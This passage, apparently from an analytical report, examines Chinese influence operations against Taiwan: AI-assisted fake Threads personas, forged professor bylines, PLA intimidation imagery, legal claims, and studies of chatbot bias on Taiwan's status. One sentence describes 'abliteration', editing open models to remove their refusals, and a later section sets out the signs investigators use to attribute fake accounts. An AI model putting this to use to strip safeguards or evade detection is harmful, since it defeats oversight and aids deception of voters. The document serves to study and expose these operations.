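The quick deletion suggests a person was checking the page. Someone probably copied too much text from a chatbot window and noticed after publishing, though a faulty script could also have made the mistake before a supervisor corrected it.

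The line proves that the farm used AI for at least one article, but it does not show how many others were produced this way or who paid for them. A farm that only wanted Taiwanese readers for its advertisers would have good reason to write the same prompt, so a political purpose can only be inferred from what the farm publishes and who runs it. The OECD's database of AI incidents recorded the case in February 2026 and several Taiwanese outlets reported it, but all of them relied on the same discovery by Wang's team.

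Some Chinese operators appear to work without language models. Jao also describes a network from China that Meta disrupted and reported in March 2026. Its operators connected through Taiwanese internet addresses, criticised the DPP on several Facebook pages and posed as ordinary advertisers, spending about 15,000 dollars on ads paid for in Hong Kong, Chinese and Taiwanese currency. They appear to have coordinated this by hand.

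### Forged papers in the 2024 campaign

Forged documents are another kind of written propaganda that people might now assume to be AI-made. ASPI found a separate operation in the 2024 campaign, probably run from China, that it judged more sophisticated than the accounts promoting the "Secret History". On 17 December 2023 an anonymous user uploaded what looked like leaked Taiwanese government papers to BreachForums, a forum for criminal hackers. One of the papers claimed that Taiwan's military intelligence had funded a podcast, *Complicated Things in a Nutshell*, as part of its media warfare against the mainland. Users on X shared the upload at least 82 times. HK01, a Hong Kong news site launched by a pro-Beijing businessman, reportedly received similar papers by email, and it ran a story about them on 4 January.

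Three days later another anonymous forum user uploaded a DNA test that supposedly proved Lai had an illegitimate child. Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers thought it was probably fake, and ASPI agreed. The DNA fragment sizes did not line up in their columns, and the box for the laboratory's interpretation lacked the usual conclusion.

Fake accounts mentioned "Lai Ching-te's illegitimate son" nearly 20,000 times on X, Facebook, YouTube and other forums. More than 13,000 of these mentions came on 12 January, the day before the vote, leaving fact-checkers almost no time to respond. The *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper that reportedly takes instructions from Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, covered the allegation at about the same time.

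Nobody has shown that AI was involved in either the paternity test or the "leaked" papers. ASPI's evidence of AI in that election concerns the video presenters, who were part of the other operation. The accounts that spread the test seem to have been made with older methods. Almost all of those on X had reposted an account that Meta had tied to a Chinese network, and they posed as Indian citizens, mostly posting against India's ruling party in the state of Manipur. One, under the name Ayush Satyal, used a photograph that seems to belong to an unconnected engineer in Nepal, a clue that an AI-generated face would have avoided. The test was also the only thing this supposedly Indian account had ever posted about in Chinese, so its operator apparently put little effort into the persona.

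### Invented Taiwanese on Threads

In 2026 several investigators found more elaborate personas on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. According to Dartmouth, Taiwan accounts for 24 per cent of Threads' worldwide traffic despite having only about 23 million people, so the platform is an obvious place to look for Taiwanese voters.

Some of the accounts appeared months before the vote. Charlene Lin's *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts* (2026) describes 294 coordinated accounts that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found on Threads. They started in May and showed attractive Asian women who supposedly wanted to marry Taiwanese men. NewsGuard's claim that they were "poised" to push voters towards China was a prediction. Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026) reports that in June a cybersecurity expert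 suspected a set of coordinated false posts on Facebook was a Chinese test run for the November vote. Neither scheme needed AI. Romance fraudsters, for example, have long used stolen photographs.

In November Taiwan's government reported nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta as suspected parts of a Chinese campaign (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections*, 2026). Most of the accounts were less than four months old and had similar Chinese names with different numbers attached, as if someone had registered them in batches. Investigators sorted 2,400 of them into 27 groups by name, according to 曾's summary of an internal government analysis. About 74 per cent of these gave their location as China, about 25 per cent did not disclose one, and 1 per cent gave Russia.

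Officials said that some of the accounts first posed as ordinary Taiwanese and shared everyday material such as fortune-telling. Later they criticised the government and attacked candidates, and some announced that they were so disappointed with the ruling party that they would not vote. Security officials also told SETN about accounts on sport or group purchases that suddenly switched to long political posts, apparently on a schedule. Some posed as DPP supporters, and others as fortune-tellers who made political predictions from tarot cards. These tactics closely resemble the advice on joining Facebook communities that researchers at Base 311 published in 2018.

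Meta confirmed that it had removed the accounts, many of which its own systems had already disabled, but unlike the officials, it called them low-quality fakes that had not posted about the election and mostly had no followers. The two descriptions are compatible if the officials meant a few well-developed accounts and Meta meant the rest. Meta has an interest in playing down the problem, but it also has complete data on its accounts, so it is probably right about most of them. The listed locations also support Meta's description, because a fake account that gives China as its home is poorly disguised. Long posts on a fixed schedule are what one would expect from accounts connected to a language model, but a clerk with prepared texts and ordinary scheduling software could produce them too, so AI use is only suspected.

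Doublethink Lab identified 243 suspected China-linked Threads accounts with a much larger audience. They posed as Taiwanese and mostly criticised the DPP. Posts from 100 of them attracted more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026), published six days after the vote. The average was more than 250,000 views per account, though a few popular posts could account for much of the total, and the same user may have seen many of the posts.

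These figures measure reach and don't show who or what wrote the posts. The accounts are suspected of using AI, mainly because Doublethink Lab was also working with researchers at Vanderbilt University who had found AI-assisted accounts in the same weeks.

### Vanderbilt's personas

The Vanderbilt research appeared in The New York Times four days before the local elections. Barnes (2026) reports in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, a Portuguese edition of the story, that a group aligned with the Chinese government is believed to control the fake accounts. The accounts first posted about food, animals and celebrities, or shared sexually suggestive pictures, and later turned to politics.

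The researchers used a Vanderbilt tool that compares tone, word choice and other language patterns to tell human writers from automated accounts. webindia123 reports that in October and November they found traditional fake activity, AI-powered fake activity, and a mixture of the two. They called some of the mixed accounts "cyborgs" because the accounts combined AI-generated images with text by human operators. Some accounts posted during business hours, which also suggests that people were running them.

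The slowest operators spent months posting provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram, then gradually began to post about politics on Threads as the elections approached. This order makes sense because Threads is tied to Instagram, so followers on one can easily follow the same person on the other. Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt political scientist who had studied the GoLaxy papers, was struck by the operators' patience. He said AI was making it easier to create online identities that could earn credibility within a social network. An operator can, for example, post a new picture of a generated woman every day.

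Other accounts seemed to support the DPP government but interacted with pro-China accounts, which helped spread pro-China messages. Such accounts might reach DPP voters who would ignore an open critic. They are also very difficult to identify from their posts alone, because real DPP supporters often argue with pro-China accounts and spread their messages by doing so.

AI use is inferred in this case. The inference from the pictures is fairly strong, because invented people who appear in dozens of generated images leave many chances to spot an error. The inference from the text depends on how often the detection tool is wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that it examines 100,000 accounts, 500 of them machine-run, and flags 95 per cent of the machine-run accounts and 1 per cent of the human ones. It would flag 475 machine-run accounts and 995 real people, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts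 would be innocent. Any tool that looks for something rare has this problem. The Vanderbilt team's case is better than the example suggests because the researchers also looked at how the accounts behaved over time, and it is hard to find an innocent explanation for a long run of glamour pictures followed by politics just before an election.

Many of the personas resemble the ones GoLaxy planned, but the resemblance does not show that GoLaxy built them. Anyone can now make a consistent set of pictures of an invented person, and starting with pets and food is not a secret tactic.

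### Professors who did not write their columns

Some operators used real people's names instead of inventing them. They put the names of at least 14 professors on articles in favour of unification. A week before the vote, SETN reported that Taiwan's security agencies had traced such columns to content farms and Facebook pages set up by Beijing, including WeTalk and Freedom Guard. The agencies said the names of dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars had been used. The sites automatically republished news from pro-China media and mixed in columns under the scholars' names that attacked the government and described Taiwan's security as bleak.

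A professor's name gives an article authority that a new account lacks, and a reader who looks the name up will find a real university page. In 2023 the RAND researchers forecast something similar, that forgers would be able to imitate a specific person's writing. Scholars are easy to imitate because much of their writing is public, and a language model could learn a professor's style from a few articles. But a forger who only wants the name does not need the style, since most readers have never read the professor's work.

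The security agencies said the operators used AI and fake accounts to make the material seem more popular. They presented no trace of a model, such as the one Wang's team found, and the automatic republishing needs only a simple script. They also noted that the accounts were active during office hours. AI use is therefore only suspected, mainly in how the columns were spread. The false bylines are much easier to establish, because the professors can say they did not write the articles.

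## Military intimidation and legal claims

The columns that appeared under Taiwanese professors' names described the island's security as bleak. China's armed forces and police promote the same idea under their own names, using rockets, warships and wanted notices. Election monitors mostly look for disguised accounts, so they see less of this psychological and legal warfare. Generative AI's known role in it is also much smaller.

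### Justice Mission 2025

The PLA held its most recent publicly named exercise around Taiwan, Justice Mission 2025, in December 2025. *Creeping Closer*, by Reed, Connell and Walberg, reconstructs it almost hour by hour. The PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, announced the exercise early on 29 December, less than two weeks after Washington approved a record US$11.1 billion in arms sales to the island. It declared eight danger zones, five of which cut into Taiwan's 12-nautical-mile territorial waters. On the second day, artillery units in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, fired 27 rockets into the sea. Taiwanese media reported that ten of them landed within 24 nautical miles of the coast, closer than in any earlier live-fire drill. No Chinese ship entered the territorial waters.

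The command and the coast guard released posters throughout. In *Justice Mission–2025*, Walberg describes a shield bearing the Great Wall that turns back American transport planes, hammers striking the north and south of the island under the slogan "Seal Ports, Cut Lines", and handcuffs around Taiwan while coast guard ships choke off its ports. On another poster, arrows pierce green worms representing the DPP. Walberg thinks the posters and the official statements that followed shared a message: the punishment is just, American help will not arrive, and life will return to normal once the Taiwanese reject leaders who favour independence.

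Taiwan's military had counted 46 pieces of disinformation by the evening of 30 December, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's military highlights Chinese disinformation during large-scale drill* (2025). The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, claimed that coast guard ships had quarantined four Taiwanese ports. According to online videos, PLA forces were within nine kilometres of the southern coast. That number may come from the exercise chart, where the edge of one danger zone ran just under five nautical miles, or about nine kilometres, from the southern shore. Someone could have mistaken that boundary for a ship's position, or pretended to.

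The clearest AI-made item was a Chinese military video of humanoid robots, microdrones and armed robotic dogs attacking Taiwan. *China fires rockets on second day of drills around Taiwan* (Sobhan, 2025) describes the video as AI-generated. It showed imagined future weapons, so viewers were unlikely to mistake it for news. The other prominent items were mostly made without AI or are of uncertain origin.

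| Item | Was it made with AI? |
|---|---|
| Robots attacking Taiwan | Yes, and obviously fictional |
| "Drone" footage of the Taipei 101 skyscraper | Disputed |
| J-20 stealth fighter apparently over Pingtung, in southern Taiwan | No, a photograph taken over mainland China |
| Quarantined ports | A false written claim, with no sign of AI |
| PLA forces within nine kilometres | False, but nobody has shown that AI was used |
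| Posters | Not established |

### The view of Taipei 101

The Taipei 101 footage caused the most argument. State broadcaster CCTV showed a grey night-time shot of a passenger plane crossing in front of the tower, supposedly filmed by a PLA drone. Lieutenant General Hsieh Jih-sheng of Taiwan's defence ministry replied that no Chinese drone had come within 24 nautical miles of the coast. Bruyas (2025), in *Taiwan dismisses China's Taipei 101 drone footage as AI-made*, reports that Taiwanese fact-checkers judged the footage likely to be AI-processed. But in Su and Lu's *China Heightens Propaganda Efforts During Drills Around Taiwan*, digital security specialist Paul Liu called it "highly likely to be real". The full version stutters briefly as the camera changes direction, which a stabiliser or a drone can cause.

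The news site Domino Theory pointed out that a wider version of the picture shows the Danjiang Bridge, on the coast roughly 20 kilometres from the tower. The relative sizes of the bridge and the tower indicate roughly where the camera was. If the camera were 5 kilometres offshore from the bridge, the tower would be 25 kilometres away, and the bridge would look five times too large beside it. At 60 kilometres offshore, the tower would be 80 kilometres away, and the bridge would look only a third too large. Domino Theory concluded that the camera was far outside Taiwan's territory.

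Hsieh and Liu may both be right, since the film could be genuine and shot through a very long lens. The fact-checkers could be right too, if someone used AI software to sharpen a hazy image. Military analysts also suggested a long lens to Bruyas, but a point 20 kilometres from the tower, as they estimated, would not be in international waters, because the tower is well inland and territorial waters extend another 22 kilometres from the coast.

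The Taiwanese newspaper *China Times* quoted retired officers who took the fighter picture seriously, including one who wondered whether Taiwan's radar had missed the plane. A WeChat account called Big Fish Sees Water then matched the landscape to Fengshun County in Guangdong, which anyone can check on Google Earth. Domino Theory noted that in both cases, Chinese military and state spokespeople did not say that an aircraft had entered Taiwan's airspace, but left that claim to commentators in Taiwan.

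Taiwan's NSB later reported more than 19,000 controversial messages and 799 abnormal accounts between 29 December and 2 January, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan security bureau details China’s information warfare* (2026). The bureau said AI-generated content had helped spread misinformation, but TVBS gives no figure for how much there was.

### Old footage and silent drills

The PLA's propagandists were using misleading images well before generative AI became common. During the August 2022 exercises, the state news agency Xinhua released a photograph of a Chinese soldier watching a Taiwanese warship through binoculars. The Taiwan FactCheck Center judged it to be a composite. The Associated Press, which had distributed the photograph worldwide, later told its clients that it could not establish whether it was authentic. During another exercise, Chinese media presented pictures from Taiwan's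 public livestreams as military footage, including some from a Taipei city government camera that overlooks Taipei 101, according to Radio Free Asia's *Did Chinese media air genuine footage of latest army drills near Taiwan?*.

The official videos of 2024 and 2025 openly used special effects. During the Joint Sword 2024A exercise in May 2024, the Eastern Theater Command released an animation of missiles hitting Taipei, Kaohsiung and Hualien. Defense Mirror's *China Releases 3D Animation of Missile Strike on Taiwan* describes it as a mix of real footage and computer graphics. "Vanquishing Evil", a video for the April 2025 drills, borrowed from video games and the novel *Journey to the West*, according to China Media Project's *War Games* (2025).

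AI has been used more deceptively in the unofficial material. The best-documented example is a forged clip from October 2024 in which the retired general Yu Pei-chen promises to surrender. Li (2024), in *October Chinese Disinformation Trends*, thinks the clip spread because it startled Taiwanese viewers and let Chinese viewers mock a critic who had apparently changed sides. Its spread did not depend on anyone believing that Chinese forces were close.

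The PLA has good reason to prefer real footage for its threats. Rockets did land near Taiwan, and an invented aircraft could make people doubt that too. An ambiguous picture is safer because the PLA need not defend it if someone debunks it. FTV News' *PLA’s doctored footage textbook case of psychological warfare* (2025) recounts that in December, Taiwanese users quickly turned the Taipei 101 film into jokes, including one with Winnie the Pooh, a common nickname for Xi Jinping, overlooking Tiananmen Square.

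In early November 2026, weeks before the local elections, a senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region without announcing an exercise, a larger deployment than Justice Mission 2025. According to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), the official compared this to a robber who keeps a gun hidden in a coat pocket, so that the bank teller is frightened but nobody sets off the alarm. China said its aircraft carrier was on routine exercises aimed at no country. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks the surge was probably several overlapping operations. If so, some of the activity that Taiwanese officials interpreted as intimidation may have been ordinary training.

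Generative AI could matter more in an actual attack. In Domino Theory's *China Seeks to Shape the Cross-Strait Battlefield Through Cognitive Warfare*, Taiwanese defence analyst Tzeng Yi-suo fears a fake video in which the president offers to negotiate, followed by a cut in electricity and internet access that leaves the government unable to deny it. The video would have to reach people before the internet cut, which would also stop it from spreading. The NSB says Beijing has commissioned two companies, Magic Data and iFlytek, to covertly collect recordings in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and Hakka. It does not rule out that someone could use them to clone voices with Taiwanese accents, but no such cloned voice has appeared in an exercise.

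### What Resolution 2758 decided

Beijing's most important legal argument about Taiwan rests on Resolution 2758, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 25 October 1971 by 76 votes to 35. The resolution, which does not mention Taiwan, recognised the People's Republic's delegates as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan as president of the Republic of China.

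Beijing's case begins with the Cairo Declaration of 1943 and the Potsdam Proclamation of 1945, in which the Allies said that Japan, which then ruled Taiwan, should return it to China. Beijing argues that the People's Republic replaced the Republic of China as the government of the same state in 1949. In 1971 both governments claimed to represent all of China, including Taiwan, so Beijing holds that the UN General Assembly's decision to seat the People's Republic covered Taiwan too. UN practice gives this reading some support. The Secretariat uses the name "Taiwan, Province of China", and UN lawyers have written that Taiwan has no separate status.

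Taiwan's government replies that the Assembly decided only who should occupy China's seat. It says the resolution does not address Taiwan's sovereignty or authorise Beijing to speak for Taiwan's people, whom the People's Republic has never governed. Supporters of this view add that Japan gave up Taiwan in the 1951 San Francisco peace treaty without naming a recipient. The KMT also rejects Beijing's conclusion, but it argues that Taiwan returned to the Republic of China, which still exists. The United States takes no position on Taiwan's sovereignty but says that Beijing misuses the resolution.

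Taiwan has the better argument on the resolution's text alone, because a decision about representation does not settle who owns a territory. Inside the UN, however, Beijing's position is stronger, and its reading keeps Taiwan out of most meetings. The sovereignty dispute depends on the wartime declarations, the peace treaty and who has governed the island, and the resolution adds little to any of these.

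If Taiwan is a Chinese province, American help is interference in China's domestic affairs and stopping a ship on its way to Kaohsiung is police work, whereas a naval blockade of another state is an act of war. During Justice Mission 2025, China's coast guard called its operations "comprehensive law-enforcement patrols". The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report* (2025) emphasises the coast guard's role in rehearsing a blockade. Walberg records that after the exercise China's Taiwan Affairs Office made a similar claim about Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese-held islands close to the mainland, saying that there were no "restricted waters" there and that its patrols were lawful. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, in *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), describes the strategy as "substantive control preceding legal declaration", meaning that Beijing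 acts as though it has jurisdiction in the hope that others will come to accept it.

### Wanted notices for people in Taiwan

On 21 June 2024 China's highest court, its top prosecutors and three ministries issued guidelines on punishing "diehard" supporters of Taiwan independence. The guidelines explain how to apply existing criminal law on secession to political activity as well as violence. Promoting Taiwan's entry into international organisations reserved for sovereign states can count as secession. Courts can impose the death penalty on ringleaders in the gravest cases and try suspects outside China in their absence. The guidelines also offer leniency to people who give up their support for independence, so they can be used to persuade as well as punish.

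Beijing justifies the measures by its claim to Taiwan. Many countries punish attempts to break up the state, and China regards people in Taiwan as its nationals. Officials also say the measures target a small minority of separatists and that ordinary Taiwanese have nothing to fear. Taiwan's government answers that Chinese courts have no jurisdiction over the island and that the guidelines would punish people for ordinary democratic politics. The term "diehard" is also vague, so people have to guess what they can safely say.

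Chinese police have since named individuals. In June 2025 police in Guangzhou offered rewards for information about 20 people they accused of hacking for Taiwan's military. According to Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2025), the military's cyber command called the accusations fabricated, objected to the publication of photographs and personal details, and said Chinese law had no binding force in Taiwan. In October, police in Xiamen offered rewards for 18 alleged members of a Taiwanese psychological warfare unit, and police in Chongqing opened the investigation into Puma Shen.

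The legal basis for an accusation of secession depends entirely on whether Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic. Beijing can fairly point out that the United States has also indicted people it could not arrest, in that case Chinese military hackers, but hacking foreign computers is a recognised basis for charging foreigners.

These notices can have real consequences for people who travel to the mainland. In August 2024 a court in Wenzhou sentenced Yang Chih-yuan, a Taiwanese activist detained on the mainland two years earlier, to nine years in prison for separatism. Someone with relatives or business in China might therefore keep quiet after seeing another person's name on a list. The notices can have this effect without false accounts or synthetic faces, and nobody has shown that generative AI helped to produce them.

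### How chatbots answer on Taiwan's status

Generative AI comes closest to legal warfare when a chatbot repeats Beijing's claim as fact. The NSB, working with two police and investigative agencies, inspected five Chinese apps, DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao, for both their security and the content they generated. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* reported the results in November 2025. The Taipei Times reported that the apps consistently took the Communist Party's position on cross-strait relations. Their answers included "Taiwan is governed by China's central government", which is false whatever one thinks of the sovereignty dispute. A deputy digital minister said that government agencies could not use Chinese-made AI applications.

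A few quoted answers do not show how often the apps respond this way. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 17 models more systematically, asking each the same ten questions in Chinese and English. It counts the answers that meet its standard on Taiwan's sovereignty, a standard that someone who accepts Beijing's legal case would dispute. The table gives passing answers out of ten for eight of the models.

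| Model | Developer's country | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0 | 0 |

The Chinese models mostly did worse, but MiniMax matched Grok, and the French model also failed most of the questions. With only ten questions, a difference of one or two answers means little, but the very low scores are more informative. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5 are also the models that police in one province had reportedly tried. An operator who wanted such a model to imitate a DPP voter might have to work against its usual answers, although a model may give answers in a role that it would not give when asked directly.

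*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on questions drawn from Chinese-language news. R1 produced more propaganda, most in simplified Chinese, less in traditional Chinese and very little in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics and found that changing language did not avoid censorship. These findings seem to conflict, but a chatbot can avoid a sensitive question in every language and still add unprompted party slogans mainly in Chinese.

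Users can disable an open model's refusals through "abliteration", which edits the model to remove the internal signal that makes it decline requests. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that this leaves a bias about Taiwan that varies with the Chinese script. This suggests that part of the bias comes from what the model learned, as well as from any rule about what it may discuss.

### State media in the training data

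A model can learn Beijing's position without anyone in Beijing intending it. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a chatbot built on Meta's Llama 2 model. Asked who "our country's leader" was, it named Xi Jinping, and it gave China's national day instead of Taiwan's. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) links these mistakes to the quantity of China-centred text online. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) says it was unclear how much of the Chinese training text came from state-controlled outlets, because developers did not disclose their sources.

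*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text made for training language models. This shows that state media can enter training data through ordinary web crawls. The total covers many countries and different kinds of state outlets, so it does not measure Chinese propaganda.

In 2025, Hannah Waight, Margaret Roberts and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state-coordinated text in open Chinese-language datasets. When they gave an open model additional training on such text, its answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more favourable. Because the researchers changed the training text themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between Chinese and American chatbots. They did not test answers about Taiwan's legal status, where the same effect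 is likely but unproven.

### An uneven use of AI

The chatbot evidence does not show that AI is being used for legal warfare, because China's censorship rules would produce similar answers even if Beijing had no plan to influence Taiwanese users. There is very little documented use of generative AI in legal warfare. The guidelines, wanted notices and coast guard statements get their force from the institutions that issued them, so many AI-written versions of a wanted notice would frighten people less than one issued by the police.

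By contrast, the NSB told legislators in April 2026 that it had identified 860,000 disputed messages produced with generative AI, along with about 13,000 suspicious accounts. Whether or not that message count is accurate, AI suits this work better because fake accounts need large amounts of varied text and no visible author.

In 2025 the Foreign Policy Research Institute wrote that the PLA was building AI into all three warfares, but in the public evidence AI is common in public-opinion warfare, occasional in psychological warfare and barely visible in legal warfare. Some of its use in legal warfare may be hidden. Police have used ChatGPT to polish their reports, and a prosecutor could similarly draft a notice with DeepSeek and leave no trace. That would save time but would not make the notice more threatening. AI could do more for legal warfare by adapting Beijing's reading of Resolution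 2758 for readers in dozens of countries, under the names of apparently independent commentators.

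## How investigators trace a campaign to China

A fake Threads account doesn't show who runs it, so investigators have to infer any link to Beijing from what the account did and the traces its operators left behind. Monitoring groups, platforms and intelligence agencies mostly work in the same order. They collect posts, group the accounts that act together, look for signs of where the operators are, and then decide how confident they can be in the attribution.

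### From a pile of posts to a suspect

The investigation of a Facebook case from June 2026 involved most of these steps. Many pages published old news within minutes of each other, under headings such as "national-level alert". According to Taiwan's Central News Agency, a cybersecurity expert gathered 383 posts from 163 pages and found that most of the managers were abroad, in places such as Hong Kong, Malaysia and China. The pages operated in a way that closely matched that of Borderless, the Hebei content farm, and the expert suspected that someone was building audiences for the November elections.

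Some of these conclusions are more secure than others. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many pages to pick the same old news within the same few minutes, and the managers' locations are a good reason to think the operation was foreign. The match with Borderless is weaker because it is a judgement about style, which another content farm could copy, and the link to the elections was a prediction. Even if Borderless did run the pages, an investigator would still have to show that a Chinese official had asked for the work.

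Investigators start by looking for coordination because the opinions in the posts prove little. They look for accounts that share the same links, post at the same moments, or were created within the same few days. For example, most of the YouTube accounts that uploaded the "Secret History" videos in January 2024 were created from 5 to 8 January and had posted about nothing else. This method can also wrongly flag real people, such as party volunteers who all post a slogan within minutes of receiving it in a LINE group.

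### Signs of origin

Once investigators have a group, they look for signs of where its operators are. None of the common signs is conclusive.

| Sign | Why it may indicate China | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator location | Facebook shows which countries some pages' managers are in | Managers can hide behind a VPN, and many Taiwanese live in China |
| Payment records | The same payer or currency can connect a page to a Chinese organisation | An advertising agency may pay for unrelated clients |
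| Script conversion errors | Software that turns simplified characters into traditional ones makes typical mistakes | A Taiwanese user may paste in mainland text, and Malaysians and Singaporeans also use simplified characters |
| Working hours | Regular hours suggest paid staff | China and Taiwan share a time zone, and people also post from their desks at work |
| Shared material | Identical videos suggest a common supplier | Users copy popular clips from each other |
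| Phone numbers and IP addresses | They may show where someone registered an account or connected from | Anyone can rent both |

The BBC's "noxparable" investigation and Doublethink Lab's work on the 243 Threads accounts both relied on several of these signs. Radio Free Asia reports that some of the Threads accounts were tied to foreign phone numbers and that some posts contained traces of script conversion. Doublethink Lab also contacted three of the 14 professors whose names appeared on articles favouring unification, and all three denied writing them. Their denials are good evidence that the articles were forged, but they do not show who forged them.

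Operators also make mistakes in the personal stories they invent. In October 2026 a supposed DPP supporter wrote that a 78-year-old grandfather had fought at Guningtou, a 1949 battle on Kinmen. He would have been about one year old at the time. SETN's *新聞幕後／青鳥爺爺1歲上戰場？* (2026) reports that security researchers traced the story to an overseas account and suspected Beijing of running it to make DPP supporters look foolish. The error shows that the story was false, but a Taiwanese prankster could have made the same mistake, so the case for Beijing's involvement depends on how well the researchers traced the account.

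A sign is stronger evidence that a page is run from China if it is common among Chinese-run pages and rare among others. As a hypothetical example, if one suspicious page in 20 is run from China, the odds for any one page are 1 to 19. If 80 per cent of the Chinese-run pages and 40 per cent of the others post during office hours, that pattern doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or roughly a 10 per cent chance. If 30 per cent of the Chinese-run pages and 1 per cent of the others have a manager in China, finding one multiplies the odds by 30. A page with both signs then has odds of 60 to 19, or about a 76 per cent chance, provided the signs occur independently within each group.

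This multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent. A Taiwanese businessman in Shanghai who runs a political page as a hobby would have a Chinese location, and might paste in simplified Chinese text and pay for advertisements in yuan. All three signs would come from his living in Shanghai. Investigators who report high confidence should therefore have different kinds of evidence and have ruled out people like him.

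### The advertising payer

Watchout's tracing of the Facebook page that posted the fake drug picture of Puma Shen is one of the better examples of combining different kinds of evidence. The page had a manager in China and shared an advertising payer with the *Straits Herald*, a Chinese state newspaper.

Payment is harder to explain away than posting hours because someone had to set up an account, fund it and choose which posts to promote. A shared payer also connects the page to a named organisation, which is more specific than a location in a country of 1.4 billion people.

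The obvious innocent explanation is that the payer is an advertising agency in Fujian, the newspaper's home province, which bought Facebook advertisements for both the paper and a content farm without either client knowing about the other. Radio Free Asia's article does not name the payer, so readers cannot check this. Even if an agency did pay, a page managed from China still published a fabricated picture of a Taiwanese candidate. I think Chinese involvement is very likely and direction by the newspaper is possible.

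Prosecutors can trace a campaign much further because they can seize phones and bank records. In November they indicted a TPP candidate for Taoyuan city council, alleging that she took Chinese money and collected photographs of Taiwanese faces for 20,000 fake accounts, according to SETN's *中共每月砸30萬助選？* (2026). She denies it and calls the case political. If the allegation holds up in court, it will be better evidence of who gave the orders than any public clue on Facebook could be.

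### Who counted as a troll in 2024

Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation, used software to look for coordinated accounts on a much larger scale. Its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) covers 30 December 2023 to 6 January 2024, the second-to-last week of the campaign. The software identified 3,495 "troll accounts", which wrote 41,733 of the 2,232,393 comments in the data, or 1.87 per cent.

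"Troll" here means an account that the software placed in a group because of how it behaved. The groups commented more than ordinary users, repeated themselves, commented early in a discussion to be seen by more people, or posted at regular hours. The label does not mean that an account was paid, foreign or lying. The lab explains how the system works on its website, but its weekly report gives no thresholds or error rates.

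Some of the groups could be ordinary users. One TikTok group consisted of three accounts that mostly voiced support for Ko Wen-je around noon on weekdays, which three fans could have done on their lunch breaks. A PTT group of 156 accounts was active from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and around noon on Saturdays. The accounts might have belonged to troll-farm employees working a shift or to office workers posting when they were bored.

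The groups' politics varied as well. The Facebook group that shared the most links had 575 accounts and mainly shared criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. Other groups attacked the KMT, and the lab also saw fake accounts promoting Taiwan's government and ruling party after a national alert. This mixture could come from Beijing running accounts on several sides to deepen divisions, or from Taiwanese parties and enthusiasts acting on their own.

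The lab's main evidence of a Chinese connection was similarity of content. It scored the two largest Facebook groups as 42.6 and 37.2 per cent similar to Chinese state-affiliated media. But many of the shared subjects, such as corruption in the DPP, egg shortages and a planning dispute over Lai's family home, were also ordinary opposition talking points. On 2 January the KMT's legislators held a press conference about DPP members who owned shares in the vaccine maker Medigen. Accounts on PTT took up the subject, and Chinese state media followed on 3 January, repeating an argument that had started in Taiwan.

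The 1.87 per cent is an average over many discussions, and the trolls gathered in a few of them.

| Whose Facebook page | Role in January 2024 | Comments from troll groups, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Tsai Ing-wen | Outgoing president | 20.9 |
| Lai Ching-te | DPP candidate | 7.0 |
| Ko Wen-je | TPP candidate | 2.9 |
| Hou Yu-ih | KMT candidate | 1.8 |

More than one in five comments on the president's page came from accounts that the lab considered trolls. Two groups, with 609 accounts between them, wrote 81 per cent of those comments, or about 17 per cent of all comments on the page. A few hundred accounts can therefore write a large share of the comments on one prominent page while adding very little to the national total.

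The trolls' share of comments depends on which comments the lab counted. It was 1.87 per cent in the larger collection, but 2.41 per cent (35,895 of 1,488,050) in the smaller one the lab used to break down the results for the four platforms. Neither figure includes private LINE groups or measures how many people read the comments. Software that relies partly on repetition will also miss accounts whose operators have a language model reword every comment. The 1.87 per cent could therefore be too high, because it includes real enthusiasts, or too low, because it misses careful operators, and it can't be read as the Chinese share of the debate.

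### The bureau's 2.5 million items

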